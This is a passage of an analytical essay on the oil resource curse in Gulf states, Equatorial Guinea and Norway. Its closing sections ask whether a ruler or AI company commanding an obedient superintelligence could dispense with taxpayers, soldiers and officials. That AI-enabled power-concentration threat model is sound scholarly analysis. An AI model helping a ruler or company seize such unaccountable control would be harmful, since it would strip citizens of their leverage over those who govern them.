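The bias can also run the other way. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), Victor Menaldo argues that rulers of weak states turn to oil because they struggle to raise money by other means. Bad institutions would then lead to oil dependence, even if oil did nothing to make them worse.

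A ruler's chances of staying in power may also affect how much oil he extracts. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) models a politician who decides how much oil to extract before an election and how much to leave for later. If he might lose, he has a reason to pump quickly, because his successor would get the money from whatever is still in the ground. If he feels secure, he can wait. High oil revenue can therefore be a sign that a ruler is worried about losing power as well as a reason for him to feel safe.

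Some researchers try to avoid this problem by using changes in oil wealth that rulers don't control. Kevin Tsui (2010), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the timing and size of oil discoveries. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades. Governments can influence how much companies explore, but not how much oil is in the ground. Kristopher Ramsay (2011) used natural disasters elsewhere, which move the price of oil, and also found that oil income harms democracy. These studies make it harder to dismiss the oil curse as a result of bad institutions, although few countries have made a discovery as large as Tsui's example.

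### Protection from other autocrats

An autocratic regime can fall without democracy taking its place. In 1969, army officers overthrew Libya's king and set up another autocracy. A study that counts only transitions to democracy would leave out the king's fall.

In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes distinguished autocratic regimes that fall to a rival autocratic group from those that give way to democracy. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, they found that oil helps regimes survive mainly by making takeover by a rival group less likely. They did not find the same protection against democratisation. Dictatorships also spent more on the military as their oil income rose, which suggests that the money may deter coups.

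This does not fit easily with Andersen and Ross's finding about democratisation. The two studies define regimes differently and cover different years, and transitions to democracy are so rare that a handful of cases can affect the result. But both studies are consistent with the view that oil helps autocratic regimes hold on to power. If Wright and colleagues' explanation is right, oil money protects autocrats only when it reaches the soldiers.

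Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, argues that oil and other nontax revenue stabilises democracies as well as dictatorships. He assumes that poor citizens threaten dictatorships and rich elites threaten democracies. A dictator can use this money to spend more on the poor without taxing the rich. A democracy can use it to fund the services its voters want while keeping taxes lower, so the rich have less reason to support a coup.

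Morrison tested this with data from 1973 to 2001. He measured non-tax revenue as all government spending that taxes did not cover, so it included aid and borrowing as well as oil revenue. It averaged 27 per cent of spending in his sample. Regime changes were less common in both dictatorships and democracies when non-tax revenue was higher. As he had predicted, higher non-tax revenue was also associated with more social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies.

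Morrison found that the source of the money made little difference, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests gave different results for oil and for non-tax revenue as a whole. Counting borrowing as non-tax revenue also creates a problem, because banks and foreign governments are more willing to lend to a regime they expect to last. Some of the link between non-tax revenue and stability could therefore come from lenders avoiding governments already in trouble.

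Studies of individual rulers point in a similar direction. In *Oil and Political Survival* (2013), Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen examined more than 600 leaders' periods in office. Oil was associated with longer periods in office in autocracies and in regimes between autocracy and democracy, but not in democracies. Other minerals, apart from some kinds of diamonds, were associated with shorter ones. This doesn't fit well with the simple view that any rent protects a ruler. Perhaps rebels can seize a mine more easily than an offshore oil field, or other minerals bring in too little money to buy off rivals.

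### A curse of the Gulf?

Global averages can hide large regional differences. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. Morrison's argument about taxes may explain why. If oil can pay for schools and pensions, rich families have less reason to fear that giving poor people the vote will raise their taxes.

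Smith and Waldner go further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that the curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Most in Africa made some progress towards democracy, then stalled or slipped back. In Southeast Asia, some democratised, such as Indonesia, while others remained dictatorships.

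Smith and Waldner also think that the small Gulf monarchies give a misleading picture because of survivorship bias. In a hypothetical group of ten small autocratic sheikhdoms, five have oil. Those five attract foreign protection and become independent states, while larger neighbours absorb the others. A dataset of independent states then includes the five with oil but leaves out the five without it, which were just as autocratic. Oil appears to have caused autocracy, when it instead determined which autocracies survived as countries. Something like this happened to the sultanates of Hadhramaut in southern Arabia, which became part of South Yemen in 1967. When they correct for this bias, Smith and Waldner no longer find evidence of a curse.

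Their argument is a good reason not to apply the Gulf's experience to every oil producer, but it doesn't show that oil had no effect in the Gulf. Ten of the 15 most oil-reliant countries on Ross's list were in the Middle East. If oil matters politically only when there is a great deal of it per person, removing or discounting the Gulf monarchies excludes many of the cases where it should matter most. The remaining evidence is mainly about governments that had some oil but still needed to collect taxes.

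If oil kept an existing ruling family in power, that would also be an important effect, even if oil hadn't made the family autocratic. For an account of rulers who no longer need taxpayers, the few countries where oil paid for almost everything are more relevant than the average oil producer.

### Institutions that came before the oil

Norway found a lot of oil and remained a democracy. Robinson and colleagues argue that oil's effect on a country depends on whether politicians can trade public jobs for votes. In their model, an oil boom makes office more valuable, so the incumbent hires more supporters and becomes more likely to win re-election. These workers would have produced more in private firms, so hiring them lowers total output.

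In an invented example, a boom brings in 100 units, and each worker produces 1 unit in a private firm but nothing in a government office. If the politician hires 150 supporters away from private firms, the country ends up 50 units poorer. If merit-based hiring rules limit him to 20, it ends up 80 units richer. An oil boom can therefore make a country richer or poorer, depending on the rules already in place.

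*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) argues that oil money can weaken a ruler's reasons to adopt better rules. In this model, rulers accept limits on their power when they need people's cooperation and those people can refuse it without making themselves worse off. Oil money makes rulers need that cooperation less. A government that was already accountable when the oil arrived is likely to stay accountable, but a ruler who had few limits on his power has little reason to accept new ones afterwards.

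More money may even lead such a ruler to spend less on his country's development. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, models a dictator who values both prosperity and the benefits of office, and who divides his resources between development and his own security. A somewhat richer dictator can buy more security. As he becomes safer, prosperity matters less to him because he can also expect to keep the benefits of office.

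In one version of Zakharov's example, a dictator with 0.5 units of resources spends nearly all of them on development. With 1 unit, he spends only about 0.2 on it, and with 2 units he spends nothing. At that point he is completely safe and more spending on security would be useless, so if he gets another 0.5 units, he spends all of it on development. According to this model, a ruler may neglect the country most while he is still buying his safety and treat it better once he is safe. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the ruler cares how the country does and that there is a limit to the security he can usefully buy. Institutions that make it very costly to extend his time in office also lead him to spend more on development.

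### What local governments do with the money

Several researchers have compared municipalities within one country, because the effect of free revenue is easier to isolate when the governments share a constitution, a legal system and a national history.

In Brazil, the federal government gives each municipality a grant that increases in steps with its population. By the formula, a town that passes 10,188 residents gets about a third more than a slightly smaller town in the same state. Since towns just above and below a threshold should otherwise be alike, any difference in how their governments behave probably comes from the money. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) combined these thresholds with federal audits of municipalities picked by lottery.

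Brollo and colleagues found that larger grants led to more corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. Incumbents were also more likely to win re-election. Their explanation is that voters can't see exactly how much money the mayor has, so a mayor with a larger grant can steal more and still provide the services voters expect. Like oil money, these grants are free revenue, because they don't depend on what residents produce.

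Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, studied how oil revenue affected municipalities in Brazil. Much of the country's oil lies offshore, so it affects nearby municipalities mainly through the royalties their governments receive. Municipalities with more oil reported spending more on housing, education, health and other services. But surveys and official records showed much smaller improvements in what residents received, and in some cases none, so some of the money seems to have gone missing.

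Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz, who also studied Brazil's offshore boom, found that royalties helped incumbent mayors win re-election at first, but that the advantage later disappeared. Voters may need time to learn how much money their town is receiving.

*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Luis Martínez, 2023) compares the effects of extra tax revenue and extra oil royalties on municipalities in Colombia. Property tax revenue rose when officials updated the land register, and royalties rose with the world price of oil. Extra tax revenue improved local services such as schooling, health and water more than the same amount of royalties did.

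This fits Weigel's finding in Kananga that people pay more attention to a government that tries to tax them. But royalties also fall when the price of oil does, and a mayor might hesitate to hire teachers with money that could disappear in two years. So some of the difference could come from how unpredictable oil revenue is, rather than from taxpayers keeping watch.

The municipal studies have stronger designs than the comparisons between countries, and they are good evidence on how officials spend money they did not have to collect. But they cover elected mayors who answer to national courts and auditors, so they are weak evidence on whether an autocrat with such money can avoid being overthrown.

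### A verdict on each claim

Oil has probably prevented democratisation in autocracies with a lot of oil per person since about 1980, but not in oil producers in general. Studies of oil discoveries support a causal effect, but Latin America's experience and Smith and Waldner's work on the Gulf give reason to doubt that the effect is the same everywhere.

The evidence that oil prolongs autocratic regimes is somewhat stronger, because it does not depend on who would have replaced the regime. Oil money can buy off the public, but it may protect a regime at least as much by paying for an army that deters or resists rival autocrats.

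It is plausible, but not certain, that oil keeps individual autocrats in office. Most of the evidence compares rulers in different countries, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimate for oil fell just short of statistical significance. There is little sign that oil helps the leaders of established democracies stay in office.

The general claim that oil worsens public services is not well supported. The studies of Brazil and Colombia suggest that governments get less out of oil money than they should, and less than they get out of taxes. But a government can waste half of a large windfall and still build more clinics than it could have without the money. Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows how much the outcome can differ between autocrats with similar resource income.

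## Whom do oil-funded rulers still need, and how do they treat everyone else?

Autocrats with similar oil incomes may treat their people differently because they depend on different groups. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Equatorial Guinea and Norway all earn a lot from oil and gas, but they differ in who controls the armed forces, who runs the government and what ordinary people get.

| | Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | Equatorial Guinea | Norway |
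|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas share of state revenue | About 55% | About 83% | Roughly 80% | Roughly 30% |
| Armed force | Army, National Guard and Royal Guard, kept separate | Army, police and National Guard, with US protection | Forces under the president's relatives, plus foreign guards | Partly conscript army under an elected government |
| Top officials | Royal family in key ministries | Ruling family in key ministries | President's family and party | Ministers who answer to parliament |
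| What citizens receive | Free schools and health care, subsidies, many state jobs | The same, with more state jobs and help with housing | New roads and buildings, poor clinics and schools | Welfare for all residents, mostly paid for by taxes |
| Political say | Appointed advisory council | No parliament since May 2024 | Elections the ruling party always wins | Free elections |

Saudi Arabia relies on oil less than it used to. Its non-oil revenue tripled from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia projects 2027 budget deficit at 3.6% of GDP*. Total revenue in 2025 was about 1.1 trillion riyals, so oil still supplied more than half. Some of the rest also depends on oil, because civil servants pay sales taxes when they spend salaries funded by oil.

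Kuwait's government received 13.58 billion dinars from oil and 2.87 billion from all other sources in the year to March 2026, according to Saeed's *Lower oil income widens Kuwait's 2025-2026 fiscal gap*. Oil's share was therefore about 83 per cent. The International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts the share at about 91 per cent, counting the earnings of the state's savings fund as oil revenue.

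The government's yearly oil revenue comes to about $29,000 per citizen in Kuwait, $11,000 in Norway and $8,000 in Saudi Arabia. These rough figures suggest that the Norwegian state gets more oil money per citizen than the Saudi state, so the amount of money alone doesn't determine how a country is governed.

### Why Gulf rulers spend so much on citizens

About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, according to the IMF. Their jobs are more secure than comparable private ones, have shorter hours and pay 40 to 60 per cent more. Public wages cost over 31 per cent of GDP and energy subsidies about 7 per cent. A state housing scheme, which costs about 4 per cent of GDP, helps citizens get a house or a plot of land with an interest-free loan, although more than 105,000 families are still waiting.

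Saudi Arabia has to spread its money among about 20 million citizens, while Kuwait has about 1.5 million. The Saudi budget for 2027 still allocates 544 billion riyals, or 39 per cent of spending, to education, health, social development and municipal services. That is about twice the military budget, according to figures in Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026).

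Some of this generosity goes back to bargains that rulers made when they had less money. Kuwait's rulers once relied largely on customs duties, so the merchants who paid those duties had some influence. In 1938 the merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved after six months. Jill Crystal, in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), argues that oil later allowed rulers to buy the merchants out of politics. The merchants got contracts and protected markets, and the ruling family largely left business to them. Rulers also won allies independent of the merchants by giving other citizens jobs and services. In Saudi Arabia, the royal family bargained with tribes, whose men got stipends and posts in the National Guard.

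Oil-funded rulers also spend on their citizens because they fear revolt. In early 2011, as protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending. It included housing, higher pay and 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, so it paid for repression as well as welfare. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars and free basic food that year, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Gulf monarchs present themselves as guardians of the nation's oil wealth, so such gifts also help justify their rule. It is hard to say how much of the spending comes from fear and how much from custom.

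Small citizen populations make all this affordable, but they don't explain why rulers choose to do it. Equatorial Guinea had only about a million people at the height of its oil boom, but its ruler spent very little on their health or education.

### Families, guards and foreign troops

Oil-funded rulers still need people to guard them, and those guards could also overthrow them. Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, argues in *All in the Family* (1999) that monarchies there survived because ruling families shared out the most important posts among themselves. Relatives run the ministries that control soldiers, police and foreign affairs, so they have a reason to defend the regime and the power to replace a ruler who puts it at risk. In 1964, for example, senior Saudi princes forced out King Saud in favour of his brother Faisal. King Idris of Libya also had oil, but he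 had kept his relatives out of government and had few powerful people to defend him when army officers overthrew him in 1969.

In selectorate theory's terms, these senior relatives make up much of the winning coalition. Saudi Arabia's King Salman and his son Mohammed have narrowed that coalition. In June 2017 the king made his son crown prince in place of Mohammed bin Nayef, who also ran the Interior Ministry. That November he dismissed the prince who commanded the National Guard, and the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen. The new crown prince no longer had to share control of the armed forces with rival branches of the family. But he still needed commanders he could trust, and in 2022 his brother became defence minister.

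Rulers also protect themselves by dividing their forces. The Saudi National Guard recruits largely from tribes with old ties to the royal family, and its command is separate from the army's. James Quinlivan explains in *Coup-Proofing* (1999) that such a force only has to be able to fight the few units that could reach the palace quickly, not defeat the whole army. If plotters can't be sure of a quick victory, other officers have good reason not to join them.

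Some Gulf rulers hire foreigners as soldiers and police. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population and has recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan into its security forces. A foreign policeman is unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, and he may lose his right to stay in the country if he disobeys. When mass protests threatened the monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also sent in about 1,500 troops and police. Kuwait's rulers depend even more obviously on foreign force, because an American-led coalition restored them to power in 1991 after Iraq drove them into exile.

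These rulers still depend on soldiers, though they have changed which ones. Qatar and the UAE began conscripting their own citizens in 2014, and in 2017 Kuwait revived a draft it had dropped in 2001. Their governments wanted more troops in a dangerous region and hoped that military service would teach discipline and loyalty to young men who had grown up expecting a government job.

These conscripts have gained few political rights so far, although the mass-army thesis holds that conscription leads to them. Qatar held its first national legislative elections in 2021 and abolished them by referendum three years later. This is a weak test of the thesis, however, because the drafts are small and the rulers can hire foreigners or call on allies, whereas European governments in 1914 needed their own citizens far more.

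Officials' importance to Gulf rulers is harder to judge, because the rulers employ many people mainly to give them an income. The IMF notes that Kuwait's government is less effective than its neighbours' despite its enormous wage bill, so the state could probably manage with fewer staff, though not with none. Steffen Hertog, in *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010), describes how Saudi rulers used oil money to build a huge bureaucracy and then struggled to make it carry out economic reforms. Princes ran ministries as separate fiefdoms, and officials further down could obstruct orders. For the most important work, the rulers relied on a few well-run organisations, such as the state oil company.

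Even a large ruling family can't fill every post. Members of Kuwait's Al-Sabah family were serving as crown prince, prime minister and foreign minister, according to a cabinet statement published in November 2026 (Kuwait News, 2026). People from outside the family ran finance and public works, according to another statement (Kuwait News, 2026).

### Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, seized power from his uncle in 1979, before the country became a major oil producer in the 1990s. He brought in several hundred Moroccan soldiers to protect him and put relatives in charge of the security forces. Oil made his family very rich. In 2004 a US Senate inquiry reported that one Washington bank had held up to $700 million for the government, its officials and their relatives. Obiang's son Teodoro, the vice-president, later lost a Paris mansion and other property after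 a French court convicted him of embezzlement.

By around 2012, Equatorial Guinea's income per head was not far below Portugal's, but its life expectancy was about 20 years lower. Human Rights Watch, in *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017), found that the government had spent only 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health, and about as little on education, in the years with available data. Most of the budget went on infrastructure, including roads and a new capital in the rainforest, and Human Rights Watch documented how officials profited from the construction contracts.

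Most people in Equatorial Guinea had few ways to put pressure on Obiang. The oil lay offshore, and foreign companies extracted it with few local workers. His uncle's regime had killed or driven into exile perhaps a third of the population, including much of the educated class, so Obiang had no equivalent of Kuwait's merchants to bargain with. Eibl and Hertog's explanation also fits, since no organised mass movement was trying to take over the government.

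Obiang worried more about armed men. In 2004 Zimbabwe arrested a planeload of mercenaries on their way to overthrow him. He also survived a steep fall in oil income after 2014. This doesn't fit well with the idea that oil-funded rulers stay in power by buying off the public, since most of the public had received so little that they had little to lose.

### Norway

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, made its government answerable to parliament in 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913. Drillers found its first giant oil field in 1969, so the money went to politicians who already had to win elections and to a civil service that already knew how to collect taxes.

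Oil companies in Norway pay 78 per cent tax on their profits. The state puts its oil income into a savings fund, now worth about 20 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits spending from the fund to its expected return, currently 3 per cent a year. That spending covers around a fifth to a quarter of the budget. Norwegians pay for most of the rest through taxes, including a 25 per cent tax on most purchases.

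Norway's government therefore depends on taxpayers by choice. The guideline isn't legally binding, and parliament could abandon it and pay for much more of the budget from the fund for years. A savings fund doesn't make a government accountable. Kuwait started one in 1953, and the IMF cites an outside estimate that its assets had reached 640 per cent of GDP by the end of 2025, a higher ratio than Norway's. The IMF relies on an estimate because Kuwait keeps the figure secret, while Norway's fund publishes its accounts and reports to parliament.

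Norway fits the argument that oil does less harm where good institutions came first. But it also had a well-educated population, a large shipping industry and plenty of hydropower, so one can't attribute its success to its parliament alone.

### Kuwait's parliament

Oil money has had different political effects even within the Gulf. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have all been rich enough to offer most citizens a state job, but for decades only Kuwait had an elected parliament that could force out ministers. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb traces this difference to the threat from Iraq. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed its territory, and the emir agreed to a constitution with an elected assembly to win support at home and abroad. Later emirs closed the assembly twice, but after Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family promised to restore it, and voters elected a new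 one in 1992.

If Herb is right, Kuwait's rulers conceded a parliament because they needed citizens' political support against a foreign enemy, though not their taxes. The explanation is persuasive, but the Gulf has too few states to test it properly.

Herb also argues that the parliament slowed private-sector growth in Kuwait. Most voters worked for the state and gained little when private firms did well, so their representatives defended public salaries and resisted projects that favoured business. In Dubai, the ruling family owned many of the companies that profited from growth, and no parliament could block its plans. Dubai built airlines, ports and hotels with foreign labour, and citizens became a small minority of the population.

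In May 2024 Kuwait's new emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The IMF had previously warned that political gridlock could keep delaying economic reform, according to MEED's *IMF says ending political impasse is key for Kuwait*. The IMF's *Kuwait* (2025) reported that momentum for reform had been building since May 2024. In March 2025 the government gave itself permission to borrow for the first time since 2017.

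In August 2026 the emir, still legislating by decree, took the vote away from naturalised citizens. They could previously vote after holding citizenship for 30 years (Khaleej Times, *Kuwait amends nationality law; naturalised citizens no longer eligible to vote*, 2026). The change will matter only if elections return, but it suggests that the emir is thinking about who should vote in them.

The emir has closed parliament but still has not done everything the IMF recommends. In early 2026 Kuwait had no value-added tax, and its public wage bill and energy subsidies were still the highest in the Gulf relative to GDP. Perhaps he worries about how citizens would react, even though they can no longer vote against him.

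### New taxes, but no new votes

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Gulf rulers had to look for money elsewhere, so this was a chance to see whether people gain a political voice when a ruler starts to tax them.

Saudi Arabia cut subsidies on fuel, water and electricity. It introduced VAT at 5 per cent in 2018 and raised it to 15 per cent in 2020. The government gave poorer households cash to help with the higher prices. It also cut civil servants' allowances in September 2016, but restored them the following April after calls for protests spread online. Officials said the public finances had improved, so the calls may not have caused the reversal.

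Saudis got no new say in government in return. Their last municipal elections were in 2015, and the king still appoints the national advisory council. In 2017 and 2018 the authorities arrested clerics, women's rights campaigners and the economist Essam al-Zamil, who had questioned the planned sale of shares in the state oil company. The government did relax some social rules, for instance by allowing women to drive and cinemas to open.

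The Saudi government tripled its non-oil revenue without sharing power. But a decade may be too short to judge the effect of taxes on representation, especially as oil still provides more than half of Saudi revenue. Weigel's study of Kananga showed only that taxes lead people to make demands, and the Saudi authorities have made that dangerous. The UAE, which also introduced VAT in 2018, has let more citizens vote for half the members of its advisory council, but the council can't block laws.

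In 2026 some Gulf rulers lost their oil income much more suddenly. During its war with the United States and Israel, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia could still send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, but Kuwait's oil industry had been largely paralysed for months, according to Arab News' *'Biggest crisis for oil sector'* (2026). Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the second quarter was 97 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (2026). Kuwait responded with a law that lets the government borrow from savings reserved for future generations. A ruler with enough savings can put off asking taxpayers for money even when he can't sell his oil.

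### Migrant workers

Gulf rulers need migrants' work but not their political support. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly nine-tenths of the populations of Qatar and the UAE. They build towers, clean houses and fill most private-sector jobs, so these economies could not function without them.

Each migrant worker has very little bargaining power. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Traditionally, migrants who left a job without the employer's permission could lose that right, and strikers risk deportation. Employers can easily find replacements in South Asia and Africa, where wages are much lower. Many migrants earn several times what they could at home, but they rarely get the free housing, secure jobs and other benefits that citizens receive.

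*Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, 2016) shows how much the ability to leave an employer matters. In 2011 the UAE began to let migrants change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's consent. Earnings rose for migrants already in the country, and fewer of them went home. But firms wanted fewer new recruits and paid them less, because they had less power over workers once they arrived. The migrants who benefited did so because they could refuse a bad offer without leaving the country, not because they had become more useful.

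Outsiders have also pushed rulers to treat migrants better. After a complaint at the International Labour Organization and years of bad publicity before the 2022 football World Cup, Qatar introduced a minimum wage and made it easier for migrants to change jobs. Human rights groups say enforcement has been patchy.

Being useful may not protect a group of migrants when rulers decide it is a political risk. After Yemen refused to back the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges that had let Yemenis work there without a sponsor. More than 700,000 had to leave. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinians before the Iraqi invasion, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait pushed out most of the Palestinians who remained or refused to let those who had left return.

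Governments could also easily charge migrants more when oil prices fell. In 2017, Saudi Arabia introduced a monthly charge for each dependant of a foreign worker, and Kuwait raised medical fees for foreigners but kept care free for citizens.

Migrants' lack of political power isn't the only reason for the difference in treatment, since democracies also reserve many benefits for citizens, and most people feel stronger obligations to their compatriots. But Gulf citizens do much less of the private economy's work than migrants and receive far more from the state, so economic usefulness can't explain the difference.

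Citizenship is safer than a work permit, but a ruler can still revoke it. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship in recent years, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht* (2026). The authorities say they are dealing with forged papers and dual nationality, but Sada El-Balad reports that they also revoked the citizenship of all women who had gained it through marriage since 1987. Some of these women had been Kuwaiti for more than 30 years.

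## Could a superintelligence replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials?

Gulf rulers replaced their citizens' taxes with oil revenue and much of their labour with migrants, but they still needed people to guard them and run their ministries. A ruler who commanded an obedient superintelligence might eventually manage without taxpayers, workers, guards or officials. Machines would need to do quite different work, with quite different equipment, to replace each group.

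| Dependence | What the AI must do | Equipment | People still needed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Produce most of what workers produce now | Data centres, power stations, factories, robots | Chip makers, power engineers, repair crews |
| Force | Guard, patrol, fight and gather intelligence | Weapons, vehicles, sensors, secure communications | Arms makers, maintenance crews, commanders |
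| Administration | Gather information, decide cases, carry out decisions | Computers, networks, accurate records | Inspectors, technicians, people who supply the records |

Replacing officials would take the least new equipment, because many of them spend their days reading and writing. Replacing taxpayers would take the most, because an economy also depends on physical work such as growing food and mending sewers. A ruler could therefore stop needing clerks years before he stopped needing manual workers.

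### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people once AI can do people's work. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can affect who holds power. Once machines produce its income, a government gains much less from building schools and roads.

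Drago and Laine expect automation to start at the bottom of office-based companies and move up. A company first hires fewer graduates, because AI can do the simplest work. It then lays off junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and later their managers. They admit that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this, and that robots for physical work seem further off.

As wages shrink, so do the taxes on them, and governments come to rely on taxing the companies that make or use AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine report that company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. They suggest watching whether that share approaches the share that oil supplies in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Norway. But we can't tell from this share alone how a government treats its people, because Saudi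 Arabia and Norway treat theirs very differently.

Advanced AI resembles oil in that it takes a lot of capital to develop, a few organisations are likely to control it, and it can earn money without most citizens' help. Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them, but this would not necessarily keep money flowing to ordinary people. For example, parents might still want human teachers but have no wages to pay school fees, and the government might have no financial reason to fund schools.

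Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one they see in oil states, because AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. AI also doesn't run out, so a ruler who relies on it lacks the reason an oil-funded ruler has to develop the rest of the economy.

The mixed record of oil-funded autocrats only partly supports this argument. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt can lead rulers to provide welfare, as it did in Oman, but they don't expect it to help much when AI funds the ruler. They argue that a ruler could withdraw the welfare later, and that surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. If they are right about the drones, the behavior of Oman's rulers would be weak evidence of what an AI-funded autocrat would do.

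### When AI income is a rent

Oil earns a rent because it sells for much more than it costs to produce. AI income is a rent only if something stops competitors from pushing the price down to cost.

Suppose an AI system can do an office job for $10,000 a year, including a normal return for investors, and a human worker costs $50,000. A company with the only system good enough for the job can charge almost $50,000, so it earns a rent of nearly $40,000. If several companies offer equally good systems, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10,000 and the rent disappears. The businesses that use AI then save nearly $40,000 per job. If those businesses also compete with each other, most of the saving reaches their customers through lower prices.

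The rent can also end up with a supplier. If many companies sell AI but only one makes suitable chips, the chip maker can raise its prices and take much of the $40,000. The owner of a good site for a power station can do the same on a smaller scale. So AI income is a rent when one company, or a few that avoid competing on price, controls the AI or something scarce that it needs, but not when there are many equal sellers and plentiful inputs.

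*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers whether the leading AI companies will stay protected from competitors. They would if the best systems continued to require enormous spending and secret knowledge, but they would lose that protection if anyone could run a similar system cheaply. Carvalho thought the second outcome had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had apparently trained at low cost.

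Carvalho expects some companies to earn large profits even if nothing protects the developers of AI models from competition. Platforms such as Google and Amazon did better than the makers of internet equipment, which investors in the 1990s had expected to get rich. Companies that sell AI applications might likewise do better than those that develop the models. A government could also protect developers from competition by limiting who may develop powerful AI, for reasons of national security.

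In September 2026, the leading companies still had an advantage. The best model on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored 58, while Xiaomi claimed a score of about 46 for its best publicly downloadable model. How much extra the leaders can charge depends on the work. A shop has little reason to pay more for the best model if a weaker one can do its bookkeeping competently.

Keeping a lead also costs money. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year above its running costs but must spend $30 billion on its next system or lose its customers. Only $10 billion is rent, because the company needs the rest to keep its income. If a ruler took the whole $40 billion, his AI would still work but might soon be outdated. Oil wells need investment too, but a barrel from an old field sells for much the same price as one from a new field. AI may not run out, as Drago and Laine say, but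 its owners have to keep replacing chips and models.

These objections show that AI might not make its developers or a ruler as rich as oil does. They are much weaker evidence that citizens would keep their bargaining power, because free revenue doesn't have to come from rents. If machines grow the food and build the cars, a tax on food and cars hardly depends on citizens' work, even if competition has removed every excess profit. Carvalho similarly argues that AI could end the dependence of the rich on workers whether or not a few companies dominate the market.

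Market structure matters more for who has the money. If a few companies can keep competitors out, a ruler has to deal with a few very powerful companies. Otherwise, millions of people might own machines that earn them an income. They would then be taxpayers again, with something to hide or withhold, but because they owned property, not because they had useful skills. People who owned nothing would still have little to bargain with.

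### How the state gets the money

Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state, while private companies have built most of the leading AI systems. A ruler who wants to live on AI income has to tax these companies or take them over.

Carvalho expects income tax to fall just as unemployed people need more support. Governments would then have to strike a deal with a few AI companies, which would gain influence over public spending. This resembles the old bargains between kings and merchants. A company can move its software and patents abroad fairly easily, but a data centre and its power supply are very hard to move.

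Governments would find it harder to tax the leading AI companies if those companies were based abroad. An AI company could hold its patents in a tax haven and charge its branches elsewhere for using them, so that the branches reported little profit. A country like Portugal could lose the income tax from its office workers and have no easy way to tax the machines that replaced them.

Carvalho also describes a rich family that owns a car factory. At present, the government can tax the car sales, the workers' wages and the family's own shopping. If the family uses the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, there may be no sales or wages left to tax. This is a problem for today's tax systems, but perhaps not a lasting one, because a government could tax the land, the factory and the robots instead, and use an AI to help find and value them.

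Nationalisation would avoid some of these difficulties, and oil states did it successfully in the 1970s. But a state that seizes an oil field keeps the oil even if the engineers resign. A government that seized an AI company would get its computers and current models, and might lose the researchers who knew how to build better ones. This protection for the company would weaken as AI took over more of the research. The outcome would also depend on who commanded the most capable system at the time, since executives who controlled a superintelligence might be able to refuse the government's demands altogether.

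### Soldiers who can't refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take over the country. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders, including those of an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament. If the plotters had had machines that obeyed them, they would not have faced this refusal.

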